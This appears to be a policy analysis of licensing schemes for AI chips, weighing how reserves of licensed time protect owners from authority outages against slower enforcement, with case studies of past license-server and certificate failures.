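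Nvidia told customers that these failures were not a security problem and advised them to install a newer driver. But the error message reported a mismatch in the measurements, which tampering can also cause. The general advice in the troubleshooting guide is to stop using the device if a mismatch persists. An owner who followed this advice could have stopped using a working GPU, and an authority that relied on the same check could have refused to license it.

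A resold chip can pass attestation while the registry still lists its previous owner, because its key and certificate stay the same. A mistyped device ID could have a similar effect. Testing the chip would not reveal either mistake, and the new owner might depend on the seller to correct the record.

Large operators would have to update the registry often. O'Gara and colleagues note that a significant number of chips in large clusters fail and need replacing. A replacement chip that is not yet in the registry may sit idle even after the repair is finished.

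#### Software that is too old

A chip can also fail attestation because its driver or firmware has no matching reference values, or because Nvidia has revoked that version. The usual remedy is an update, but operators may have good reasons to keep a version they have tested with their own software.

A chip that nobody has changed could start failing license checks because the certificate for its firmware or driver reference values has expired. Intel's documentation includes a sample token for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate for the device itself is valid until the year 9999. The reference value certificates expire in October 2027 for the firmware and December 2027 for the driver. If one expires, Nvidia tells users to move to a newer version of the firmware or driver that has a valid certificate.

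#### Slow network routes

Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, at least when the authority relies on the speed-of-light limit. Suppose a lawful chip is in southern Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, but its traffic takes a long detour and the reply arrives after 25 milliseconds. By that limit, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away. That range includes Hainan, so the measurement can't rule out that the chip is in China.

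O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst in such cases. This makes sense against smugglers, who could otherwise hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, but an honest owner with a poor connection then has to prove where the chip is in some other way. Taking repeated measurements and using the fastest reply helps if the delay comes from temporary congestion, but not if the traffic always takes the long route.

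Losing a nearby server would have a similar effect. Tokyo is about 5,300 kilometers from Singapore, so a circle around Tokyo large enough to include the Malaysian chip also includes much of China. A scheme that could stop chips would therefore need spare servers in each region.

#### Sites without an internet connection

An air-gapped site, one kept off outside networks, cannot use the normal online checks. Trust Outpost, a product described in Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, partly solves this problem for attestation by storing reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it and would presumably have to refresh the stored data from time to time.

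Location is harder to check at air-gapped sites, because a courier can carry licenses and nonces but can't carry a signal whose delay must be measured in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to reconcile location checks with air gaps. An authority could send inspectors instead, but BIS has few available. Otherwise it would have to exempt these sites or refuse them licenses, although some may be among the most carefully guarded.

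### When a company retires its verifier

All of these checks require the verifier to operate for as long as the chips do, which is not guaranteed. For example, Intel ran a service that verified reports from the older form of attestation for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that protects small areas of a processor's memory. Intel shut the service down in April 2025.

Intel had announced the closure in advance and offered a newer method that lets customers run their own verifiers. Some older processors do not support that method. They could still run ordinary programs, but their owners lost the standard way to prove to a remote party that SGX was protecting their data. If an operating license had depended on that proof, the processors would have stopped once their remaining allowance ran out, unless the authority had accepted other evidence.

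## How long chips keep running when the authority cannot be reached

When the issuing authority goes offline, chips keep running on the usage allowance they already hold, so the harm depends on the size of that allowance and the length of the outage. No published design specifies both numbers, but a few simple assumptions show how they interact.

### A four-day outage

Suppose each license adds T days to a chip's allowance, and the chip renews when it has a reserve of B days left. In Petrie's firmware design, the reserve would be spare licenses in the chip's memory, because the chip checks for a new license only when its meter reaches zero. In the 2025 design, the reserve would be unspent allowance in the security blocks, which can top up before they run out.

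A chip has B days left just before it renews and B + T days left just after. If renewals fall evenly over time, the chips' remaining allowances at any moment are spread evenly between those two values. An outage of D days stops every chip that had less than D days left when it began:

share of chips stopped = (D − B) ÷ T

The share can't go below 0 or above 1. As an illustration, take weekly licenses (T = 7), a two-day reserve (B = 2) and a four-day outage (D = 4):

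(4 − 2) ÷ 7 ≈ 29%

No chip stops in the first two days. After three days about one in seven has stopped, and after nine days all have.

Lost computing grows faster than the length of the outage. Until the last chip stops, the average chip loses (D − B)² ÷ 2T days of computing. In the four-day outage that is 0.29 days, or 7% of what the chip would otherwise have done. In a six-day outage it is 1.14 days, four times as much.

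### When all licenses run out together

Renewals might not be evenly spread. A data center could switch on all its chips on the same day and renew them as a batch, or a regulator could issue licenses that all end on the same date. Every chip would then have the same number of days left, and how long the chips kept running would depend on when in the renewal cycle the outage began.

If all chips renew together, with the same weekly licenses and two-day reserve, they all stop two days into an outage that begins just before a renewal, or nine days into one that begins just after. A four-day outage stops them only if they have less than four days left when it begins, which is true for two days out of every seven. The chance of losing all the chips is therefore 29%, the same figure as the share of chips lost in the earlier case.

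A long outage can also cause later renewals to bunch up. In the evenly spread example, 29% of the chips have an empty meter when the authority comes back. If they all receive a seven-day license at once, they will all reach their two-day reserve five days later and request the next license at the same time.

### Protection from outages slows enforcement

The same arithmetic applies when an authority stops chips on purpose, because it does so by withholding licenses. The first chip stops B days after the decision and the last one after B + T days. With weekly licenses (T = 7) and a two-day reserve (B = 2), a chip whose license was renewed just before the decision can keep running for nine days.

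Each extra day of reserve therefore protects lawful owners from one more day of outage, but also lets anyone the authority wants to stop keep computing for one more day. The table shows a few combinations.

| Each license adds | Reserve | Chips stopped by a four-day outage | Last chip stops after a deliberate halt | Licenses per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 days | 100% | 3 days | 365 |
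| 7 days | 2 days | 29% | 9 days | 52 |
| 30 days | 2 days | 7% | 32 days | 12 |
| 1 day | 7 days | None | 8 days | 365 |
| 7 days | 7 days | None | 14 days | 52 |

Daily licenses with a seven-day reserve keep every chip running through the four-day outage and allow a deliberate halt to finish a day sooner than weekly licenses with a two-day reserve, but they require seven times as many licenses. Longer licenses reduce the number of chips that an outage stops, but they guarantee only that some chips keep running, and they make enforcement much slower.

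The authority cannot both let every chip run for a week without contact and stop every chip in less than a week. It could give longer reserves to owners it trusts, but thieves might then prefer to steal those owners' chips.

How much the delay matters depends on the purpose of the licenses. A smuggler who expects to use a chip for five years gains little from nine extra days, which are about 0.5% of that time. Even with a month's delay, a smuggled chip would be a poor investment. If licenses are meant only to enforce export controls, a reserve of several weeks seems well justified.

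A reserve can delay an emergency halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" for dangerous AI development, and they expect a registry of chips to help regulators identify violations in near real time. They list revoking offline licenses among the possible responses. But if revocation means refusing the next renewal, a regulator who discovers a dangerous training run on Monday might have to wait until Wednesday of the following week for the last chip to stop. A shorter reserve would stop the chips sooner but make an accidental shutdown more likely.

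A similar problem arises when computers on a network share files. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed giving each computer a time-limited right, called a lease, to use its own copy of a shared file. If a computer with a lease loses contact, the file server waits for the lease to expire before letting anyone change the file. A shorter lease reduces that wait but requires the computers to contact the server more often. Their example used a ten-second lease. Licenses for AI chips would probably need to last days, because a courier or a repair crew may have to restore the supply of licenses.

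### How long the proposed licenses would last

Petrie (2024) treats spare licenses on a chip as ideal but a stockpile of them as a threat. Petrie leaves the regulator to decide how many spare licenses to allow, and the regulator should reduce the burden on owners while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

With the 6.8-day license calculated earlier, an owner who always kept four spares could keep a chip running for at least 27 days without the authority. A deliberate halt could then take up to 34 days. Petrie suggests preventing stockpiling by requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses. If the regulator demanded this proof for every license, the chip would have to run out before its owner could ask for more, leaving no reserve. A regulator could avoid this by allowing a fixed number of unused licenses.

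The 2025 paper treats a broken connection as one of the threats to the system. Petrie recommends licenses that stay valid long enough ("e.g., days") to restore communication by another route, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These remedies are sensible for a cut cable, but they do not help if the authority's own signing system has failed, because it could not sign the nonces it received.

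The courier also has to finish the round trip before the reserve runs out. Renewal could also fail while the signing servers are working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that regulators could make renewal depend on a chip reporting its activity or location. If they did, a failure in the required reporting system would block renewal.

A license with an end date loses usable time during delivery, so a seven-day license that spends three days with a courier gives the owner four days of use. A license for a fixed amount of work loses nothing in transit. When the meter counts operations, as in Petrie's 2025 design, the owner can also make the reserve last longer by postponing less urgent work. At half the chips' usual load, a two-day reserve would last four days.

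In their proposal for voting on AI agents, Chandra and colleagues match the license's expiry to the voting period, so that reauthorizing the agent also renews its license. A longer period means fewer votes and fewer renewals to miss, but people who regret their decision may have to wait longer to stop the agent.

Web certificates are a working example of frequent renewal. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues them, offers certificates that last six days. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the service, recommends in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that they be renewed every two to three days, which leaves a reserve of three to four days. The lifetime is short because revoking certificates does not work very well, and a stolen key may therefore remain useful until its certificate expires.

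Certificate renewal software has the same kind of margin. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, its Certbot program renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. That leaves 30 days to renew the default 90-day certificate before it expires, and three days to renew a six-day certificate.

Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, explains that Let's Encrypt originally chose 90-day certificates to encourage automation while still allowing people to renew by hand. Now that automation is common, it plans to reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Certbot renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains, so the change would cut the reserve from 30 days to 15. Air-gapped AI chips are more like the older websites that renewed by hand, which is a reason to give them longer licenses.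 An expired certificate is also a milder problem than an expired operating license, because browsers warn visitors away but the web server keeps running.

### Power cuts during an outage

The formula assumes that the chips stay on. If a restart resets the allowance to zero, as in Petrie's 2025 design, a power cut of a few seconds erases a reserve of two days or two months. If the authority is unreachable then, the chip stays idle until contact is restored.

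The main firmware design handles power cuts better because a chip can restart with a spare license, but each power cut while the authority is unreachable would use up one spare.

A single storm or flood can cut both a data center's electricity and its outside connections on the same day, so the reserve may be gone just when the owner needs it. Backup generators would help if they took over before the chips lost power.

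Routine repairs can have a similar effect. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that host maintenance, system reboots and Linux kernel faults together caused 17.6% of the interruptions to a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The engineers typically fixed faults in the kernel, the core of the operating system, by rebooting the server. If a reboot also cleared the GPUs' allowances, fixing a brief fault this way would make those GPUs unusable until the outage ended.

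### Why one stopped chip can halt a training run

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning all the GPUs exchange results before starting the next step, so one stopped GPU holds up the rest. The operator has to replace it, reconnect the GPUs and restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training progress.

Interruptions to AI training are already a serious problem without hardware licensing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs.

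Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of useful training out of every 18, or 44%. *MCCL* (2026) separately estimates that the first failure in a cluster of the same size is likely within half an hour if each network link lasts five years on average.

An occasional licensing error would hardly matter to the largest operators. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day, and the single wrongful rejection a day in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip site would raise that to 81. A licensed spare could replace the rejected chip.

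An outage that outlasts the reserve is much worse. If 100,000 chips have weekly licenses and evenly spread renewals, then once the two-day reserve is over, one chip stops every six seconds:

7 days ÷ 100,000 = 604,800 seconds ÷ 100,000 ≈ 6 seconds

That is nearly 180 times the ordinary failure rate, and the job could not restart before more chips stopped. Spare GPUs would not help for long because their licenses would be running out too. In the four-day outage, the training run would lose about two days, or half its time, while the average chip would lose only 7%. The owner might recover some of the difference by running smaller jobs on the chips that still work.

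Meta's engineers limit the effect of ordinary failures by dividing the GPUs into replicas, groups of thousands that each train on different data. A failure then takes one group offline while the others continue. In Salpekar and colleagues' test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%.

Evenly spread licenses would defeat this remedy. In a replica of 4,000 GPUs, for example, a chip would stop about every two and a half minutes once the reserve ran out. All other replicas of that size would lose chips at the same rate, so soon none would be complete.

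For this kind of work, it is better if all the licenses run out together. The job can then run for two to nine days after the outage starts, depending on when the licenses were last renewed, or 5.5 days on average. If renewals are evenly spread, it can run for barely more than two days. A company that uses its chips to answer customers' requests would probably prefer to spread the renewals, because it can still serve most of its customers with 71% of its chips.

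### The signing load and the queue after an outage

Spreading renewals also helps the authority, which must sign every license. Petrie's 2025 paper assumes 1,000 security blocks per chip in its own estimate, a tenth of the number in the earlier calculation. At two licenses per block per day, a million chips would need 2 billion signatures a day, or an average of about 23,000 a second.

The paper's five-year total of 36 trillion licenses is ten times too high, since the same assumptions give about 3.65 trillion. The mistake does not affect the argument it appears in, because Petrie uses the total only to show that a random nonce is very unlikely to repeat, and a smaller total makes repetition even less likely.

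Two billion signatures a day is a lot by the standards of existing services. In a December 2024 statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt* (2024), Let's Encrypt considered the possibility that shorter lifetimes would require it to issue 20 times as many certificates. A longer extract on Slashdot, a technology news site, gives figures of 5 million certificates a day at the time and perhaps 100 million a day within the next decade. The chip authority would sign 20 times as many licenses a day as the 100 million certificates. The comparison is rough, since issuing a certificate involves more than signing it, but the chip authority would also have to check who was entitled to each license.

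Longer licenses reduce this load in proportion. Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic by 90%, and that longer leases helped little more because the checks were by then a small part of the server's work. A licensing authority has less other work than a file server, so going from two licenses a day to one a week would cut its load by a factor of 14. It would also add 6.5 days to the time needed for a deliberate halt.

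A mass restart would strain the authority more than its average load does. If all million chips restarted at once, a billion security blocks would each need a new license. An authority with just enough capacity for its normal load would take 12 hours to sign those licenses. To finish in an hour, it would need 12 times that capacity, most of which would normally be idle. Without that extra capacity, a restart at a single site with 100,000 chips would occupy the whole authority for 72 minutes.

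A queue forms after an outage even if no chips have restarted. In the four-day example, 57% of the chips (4 ÷ 7) have missed a renewal and are waiting for a license, including the 29% that have stopped. The authority should serve the stopped chips first. This happens automatically if it handles requests in the order they first arrived, but not if each retry sends a chip to the back of the queue.

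Amazon's cloud business had trouble with this kind of queue in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database failure prevented its management system from renewing its leases on physical servers, and the leases expired over about two and a half hours. When the database recovered, there were so many leases to restore that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse." Engineers had no established procedure for this and needed another three hours to restore all the leases. Customers' programs already running kept running, because an expired lease only blocked changes such as starting new ones. With fail-closed operating licenses, chips whose allowances had run out would have stayed idle for those three hours as well.

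### Why the longest outage matters more than annual uptime

Online services usually describe their reliability as annual uptime, the percentage of the year they work, but this is a poor measure for an operating license because it does not show whether the downtime came all at once. A service with 99% uptime is down for 3.65 days a year, which could be one outage or many short ones.

An authority with higher uptime can still stop more chips if its outages last longer. Suppose one authority fails 88 times a year for an hour each time. Its uptime is about 99%, but chips with a two-day reserve can keep running through every outage. Another authority has a single nine-day outage in ten years. Its uptime is 99.75%, but if it issues weekly licenses, every chip stops before the outage ends.

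A chip's reserve of licensed time has to be longer than the longest single outage that lawful owners should be able to survive, because a rare failure can cause most of the harm. Gray and Cheriton left failures out of their calculation of average delay because they assumed failures were too rare to affect it, which was reasonable for ten-second leases on files.

That outage should be measured from the owner's side, starting when a chip could last renew and ending when its new license arrives. By this measure, the AWS failure lasted up to 5 hours and 40 minutes for a server at the back of the queue, more than twice as long as the database fault that caused it. Two outages a few hours apart can also amount to one long outage if the authority fails again before it clears the queue.

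If several governments have to sign each license, just one failing to reply can start an outage. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as one of the major open questions for training runs that need approval from several parties.

An authority would have to set the reserve before it knew how long its worst outage would last. A few years of good service would be weak evidence that the reserve was large enough, because an outage long enough to stop every chip might happen only once in a decade.

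## What happened when other products depended on a license server

No authority issues operating licenses for AI chips yet, so the best evidence on how such a system could fail comes from other products that stop working, or lose features, without their maker's permission. Computer games, Windows, online music and a national mobile network have all had such failures. Most known cases were large enough to make the news, so they are a better guide to how these systems fail than to how often they fail.

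### Servers that turned away paying customers

In 2010 the game publisher Ubisoft began requiring players of some PC games to stay online even when playing alone. According to Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some*, a game halted if it lost its connection to Ubisoft's authentication server. The first two games with this requirement were Assassin's Creed II and Silent Hunter 5. One Sunday in March, attackers flooded the servers with traffic, and some players could not start either game for about seven hours.

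Ubisoft apologized the next day. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ubisoft apologises after DRM server fail*, the company insisted that the servers had not gone down and that 95% of players were unaffected. Yam's *Ubisoft Revive DRM Servers After DDoS Attack* gives later recovery times, with partial service at 10pm and full service at 1am. Either the recovery took longer than Ubisoft said or the attackers had struck again.

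By 2012, Ubisoft had stopped requiring a permanent connection. It confirmed in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012) that players of its next big release would activate the game once and could then play alone offline, on as many machines as they liked. After activation, an attack on the servers could not interrupt a single-player game. A licensing authority could not use this remedy, because withholding permission can't stop a chip that needs it only once.

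Microsoft had a different problem in August 2007 with Windows Genuine Advantage, a program that checked whether a copy of Windows was legitimate. Staff accidentally put unfinished code on the live servers, which then rejected genuine copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the program was designed to fail open, so every copy would have passed if the servers had been down, but this didn't help because the servers were still running.

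Engineers removed the faulty code in less than half an hour. This fixed the activation of new copies but not the checks on existing ones. The engineers assumed it had fixed both, and they lacked the monitoring to notice that it hadn't. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) says the trouble lasted nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30pm on Friday to about 11:15am on Saturday. Fewer than 12,000 computers had failed the check. They kept running but lost some features, including visual effects and optional updates, and displayed a message that the copy of Windows was not genuine.

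Microsoft promised better monitoring, faster escalation and more checks before anyone changed the live servers. It also admitted that after engineers had fixed the problem, it had told some customers the fault might last until Tuesday. One commenter under the post, a software consultant in Germany, had spent two hours on the phone and online without finding anyone who knew about the fault. The consultant had also accused their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the license key.

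A brief error like this would do less harm under an operating license. The Windows program acted on the wrong answer at once, whereas an AI chip that the authority wrongly refused would keep running on its reserve. With the two-day reserve in the earlier examples, a 20-hour error would stop only chips that restarted. If the error outlasted the reserve, though, the chips would stop altogether, which is much worse than losing some visual effects.

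A more recent failure hit Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Requests to Google Cloud's programming interfaces go through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within quota. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the failure came from a quota check that Google had added two weeks earlier. The code first ran when someone entered a policy change with blank fields. The change spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control in every region.

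Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check within 40. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Amazon had the same kind of problem four months later, when its expired leases overwhelmed the system that renewed them.

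Some copies of Service Control apparently treated the blank fields as a refusal instead of crashing. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that Spotify's requests failed throughout the outage because Google's system could still identify Spotify but could not confirm what it was allowed to do. There is no count of the users who lost service, but ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected and reports a total disruption of about seven hours. Google's status page was also down, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice.

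Google promised to introduce such changes gradually and to make its programs wait for random intervals before retrying. A licensing authority could do both. But Google also promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open when a check breaks, and the authority could not do this without giving smugglers a way around the license.

### A server that was slow but not down

When a Mac opens an app from outside Apple's App Store, it may ask an Apple server whether the developer's certificate is still valid. If the Mac can't reach the server, it opens the app anyway. CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP disaster* notes that Apple had to design the check this way because otherwise apps would not work offline.

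On 12 November 2020, Apple released a new version of macOS, and the rush to install it seems to have overloaded the server. The server still responded, but so slowly that Macs kept waiting instead of treating it as unreachable. Apps took minutes to open or did not open at all, even on Macs that had not installed the new version.

Accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. *Apple's Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier* (Lawler, 2020) puts it at about half an hour, while *Last Week on My Mac* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2020) describes many users who could not open their everyday apps for several hours. Neither gives the number of users affected.

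Many people got their apps working by blocking their Mac's access to the server. The Mac then treated the server as unreachable and skipped the check. This was harmless for most of them, but a smuggler could block a chip's access to a licensing server in the same way, which is why Petrie wants chips to stop working when no license arrives.

Apple responded by letting Macs reuse the result of an earlier check for longer. MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020) lists further changes that Apple promised to make within a year, including "strong protections against server failure" and a setting to opt out of the checks. 9to5Mac later reported that Apple had made some of the changes but may have dropped the opt-out. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* still describes an online check of the developer's certificate and does not mention an opt-out.

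The Macs had to wait because the check came just before the user needed the app. An AI chip that renews its license two days early can keep computing while it waits for a slow server. But in the version of Petrie's firmware design that needs a new reply at every start, a slow server would delay every restart and be little better than one that was down.

### Expiry dates that stopped working products

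The failures described so far began on a server, but a product can also stop working because of a date in its own software, even if every server is working.

VMware makes software that lets one physical server run many virtual machines, which are simulated computers. From midnight on 12 August 2008, customers who had installed a recent update could not start their virtual machines or move running ones from one server to another. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the failure to an expiry date that developers had mistakenly left active in the finished product. The date caused the software to treat its license as expired.

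Customers could get around the fault by setting the server's clock back, but VMware warned that this could break databases, mail servers and other programs that rely on the correct time. Customers also asked whether VMware could release a patch within the hour that opened a "licensing backdoor", and the company replied that there was none. Having no backdoor is good for security, but it meant that customers had to wait for a proper fix.

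VMware aimed to release the first patch by 6pm California time that day. The fault appeared first in Australia, where midnight came earlier, so a customer in Sydney would have waited at least 35 hours. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) reports that VMware reissued the full update on 14 August. It found no reliable count of affected customers, though early reports from Australia suggested there were few. The chief executive, Paul Maritz, said quality control had failed to catch the mistake.

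The largest documented case is the failure of the British mobile network O2 on 6 December 2018. At 4:30am, a security certificate expired in Ericsson software that tracked phones as they moved around the network. The software failed, and O2's 25 million direct customers lost mobile data, as did customers of other companies that used its network. At times they could not make calls either. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirms that the same fault disrupted networks in several countries.

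Finding a fix that worked took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages, because restoring it all at once could have overloaded the network. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), the investigation report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ericsson withdrew the faulty software, and O2 gave its customers credits.

Two recent cases show that an expired certificate can also hinder the repair. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, small devices for streaming video and music, stopped working and displayed an "untrusted device" error. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, linked the failure to a problem with a certificate, which had apparently expired on 9 March after ten years.

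Many owners tried a factory reset, which erases a device's settings, and several complained that Google's help pages had recommended it. Owners who did the reset then could not set their devices up again. Google began sending out a repair on 13 March and declared the main fault fixed on 17 March, but needed until 20 March to help everyone who had done a reset (Google, 2025). The first owners to get the repair had been without a working device for about 4 days, and the last for about 11. The new certificate expires in 2045, according to the security company Bitdefender.

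Two Mac apps from Logitech, a maker of mice and keyboards, depended on a certificate that expired on 6 January 2026. The company had last renewed it five years earlier (PC Gamer, *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down*, 2026). Logitech had a new version ready the next day, but users had to download and install it themselves because the expired certificate had also disabled the apps' automatic updates (Logitech, 2026).

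An AI chip's exposure to this kind of fault would depend on its licensing design. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles and doesn't need to know the date, so a forgotten expiry date could not end a license early. The flexHEG design allows licenses with end dates and could also block a chip that misses a firmware update. If an expired certificate disabled updates, as happened at Logitech, the chip would need another way to get its firmware before the deadline. The certificates for attestation reference values also have expiry dates.

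A reserve would help only if the expired certificate stopped renewals and nothing else. The chip could then run on its remaining allowance while engineers fixed the problem. If the expiry date were in the chip's own firmware, as it was in VMware's software, the chip might stop even with weeks of allowance left.

### A missed renewal and a planned closure

Denuvo sells copy protection that publishers add to their PC games. On Sunday, 7 November 2021, players could not start dozens of games, including Football Manager 2022 and several Tomb Raider titles. VGC's *DRM chaos left major PC games briefly unplayable this weekend* quotes Denuvo's explanation that one of its internet domains had been unreachable that afternoon. Denuvo fixed the problem after an automatic alert and promised improvements, but did not say exactly how long the outage lasted or how many players it affected.

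The likely cause is that nobody had renewed the domain. PC Gamer's *A great day for DRM as Denuvo lapse renders tons of games* (2021) found that the registration had expired on 24 September and that someone had renewed it after the failure. Denuvo did not confirm this. If that was the cause, the company had more than six weeks to notice before the grace period ended and the games stopped working. A long reserve on AI chips could hide a similar mistake, since the chips would keep working until the reserve ran out. The authority would have to watch for missed renewals rather than wait for complaints.

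On 22 April 2008, Microsoft told customers of its MSN Music store that it planned to close the store's license servers. From 31 August, customers would no longer be able to authorize new computers to play the songs they had bought. The songs would keep playing on computers that already had permission, but EFF (2008) warned that customers who bought a new computer or upgraded the operating system on their old one would lose their music.

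Microsoft complained about the burden of running the servers and of updating its code whenever an operating system changed. It wanted customers to move to Zune, its newer music service. Rob Bennett, the manager responsible, said that nobody had foreseen the situation, but EFF had warned of it in a guide to copy-protected music.

After protests, Microsoft promised customers in a June letter that it would keep the servers running until at least the end of 2011. *MSN Music continues to support authorization, new license keys* (Microsoft, 2008) reproduces the letter. Microsoft therefore did not shut the servers down that August as planned, so the case is evidence of a seller's motives rather than of actual losses.

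The terms for MSN Music were also milder than the terms for AI chips would be. Customers had four months' notice and could copy their songs to CDs, which removed the protection. Songs also needed no further permission to play on a computer that was already authorized. An AI chip would need a new license every few days or weeks even if its owner changed nothing, so it would stop working if the licensing authority closed. The authority could prevent this by issuing a final license that would outlast the chip, but it would then also lose control over smuggled chips.

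### Licenses on data-center hardware today

Some data-center hardware already uses licenses. Nvidia sells software that lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server for a set period, so it can keep working through a short server outage. If it has no license, its performance falls in stages.

Licensing for GPU-sharing software is probably the closest commercial equivalent to an operating license, because the software depends on a borrowed license and performance drops gradually without one. The slowdown gives the operator some warning before work becomes impossible. A company that gives a whole GPU to one job can do without the sharing software and its license, but it could not avoid an operating license, which would cover the chip itself.

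Intel On Demand puts even less at risk. If its licensing system failed, a customer might be unable to add a feature to a server processor but could still use the machine. Both products show that data center operators will accept licensed hardware when the terms are mild.

### How far the comparison holds

There are good reasons to expect a licensing authority for AI chips to keep its servers running more reliably than a game publisher. Ubisoft had less reason to prevent server failures, because its customers had already paid and a few hours without a game did each of them little harm. Data center owners employ people to watch their systems day and night, and they could demand contracts with penalties for missed renewals. A government might also pay for spare servers, and keep them running long after a company would have closed them, if it considered the licenses important for national security.

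Testing did not prevent the O2 outage, even though O2's contract with Ericsson covered it and Ofcom judged O2's testing procedures robust. The procedures missed the fault because nobody had told O2 that Ericsson had built a certificate with an expiry date into the software. Ofcom concluded that O2 could not feasibly have done more to prevent the outage and closed the case without finding a breach. It now asks mobile companies how they manage certificates.

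The owner of an AI data center would be in much the same position. Its engineers could test the chips and keep a supply of licenses, but they could not repair the authority's servers or sign new firmware. Good engineers at the authority would help more. Google's engineers found the cause of the 2025 failure in 10 minutes, while Ericsson and O2 took about 12 hours to fix theirs. Yet Google's expertise did not prevent the failure, and recovery still took hours in some regions.

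A reserve might help lawful owners more than either contracts or expertise. The table compares the cases with the two-day reserve from the earlier examples, assuming that chips do not restart during the outage.

| Case | How long it lasted | Known scale | Would a two-day reserve cover a similar fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft, 2010 | About 7 hours | 5% of players | Yes |
| Windows, 2007 | Nearly 20 hours | Fewer than 12,000 computers | Yes |
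| Google Cloud, 2025 | About 7 hours with after-effects | No count | Yes |
| Apple, 2020 | Half an hour to several hours | No count | Yes |
| Denuvo, 2021 | Part of a day | Dozens of games | Yes |
| VMware, 2008 | One to two days | No count | Not if the date is in the chip's firmware |
| O2, 2018 | Almost 23 hours | 25 million direct customers | Not if the date is in the chip's firmware |
| Chromecast, 2025 | About 4 to 11 days | No count | No |
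| Logitech, 2026 | About a day | No count | Not if the date is in the chip's firmware |
| MSN Music, 2008 | Permanent, but Microsoft postponed it | Customers who changed computers | No |

All five failures that began with a server or a domain ended within a day, so even a modest reserve would have covered them, though five cases are too few to rule out a much longer outage. A reserve is less useful against expired certificates and would only delay the effects of a closure. Long reserves alone would therefore protect an authority mainly against server and domain failures, which are the easiest to survive.

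Faulty dates, bad updates and wrongful refusals would also affect AI chips, whatever the incentives, because they come from ordinary mistakes in complicated software. VMware's mistake affected even professionals running business servers. Overload after a restart would also occur, since chips that stopped together would all request new licenses at once. Deliberate closure depends more on politics. A government could cut the licensing authority's budget or lose interest in the policy while lawful owners still had years of use left in their chips, though it would not share a music company's motive of selling a newer service.

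Several companies dealt with these failures by loosening the check. Ubisoft stopped requiring a constant connection, Google chose to fail open, and Apple let Macs rely on older answers. They could do this because a few more pirated games or some excess cloud use would do limited harm. AI chips are a harder case, because an authority that wanted to keep smuggled chips switched off would have to fix such failures while keeping the check in force.

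## Theft, loss and replacement of the signing keys

Google could get its Chromecasts working again by sending out a new certificate. Recovery is harder for an issuing authority that loses control of a signing key, because a chip accepts only licenses that match a public key it already holds. Before the authority can switch to a new signing key, someone has to install the matching public key in every chip, which one of the published designs makes impossible.

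### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

If someone steals the key that signs licenses, the authority still has its own copy and can go on renewing lawful owners' licenses, so they can keep working. But the thief can sign licenses too, so the authority loses control and smuggled chips can run for as long as the hardware lasts.

Something similar happened to High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), Intel's system for protecting video sent between devices such as a Blu-ray player and a television. *Intel HDCP Crack, Stuxnet Worm Research Top Security News* (Prince, 2010) dates the first report that its master key had leaked to 14 September 2010. Intel confirmed that the posted code could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. TechSpot reported that Intel said existing devices would keep using HDCP and that the law offered remedies against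 any product that exploited the leak.

*Reposted* (2012), a blog post analyzing version 2 of the system, judged that the leak had effectively killed version 1. Yet the post, written nearly two years after the leak, said that readers' televisions probably still used version 1. Owners had lost nothing, and the video industry's remedy was to replace version 1 rather than repair it.

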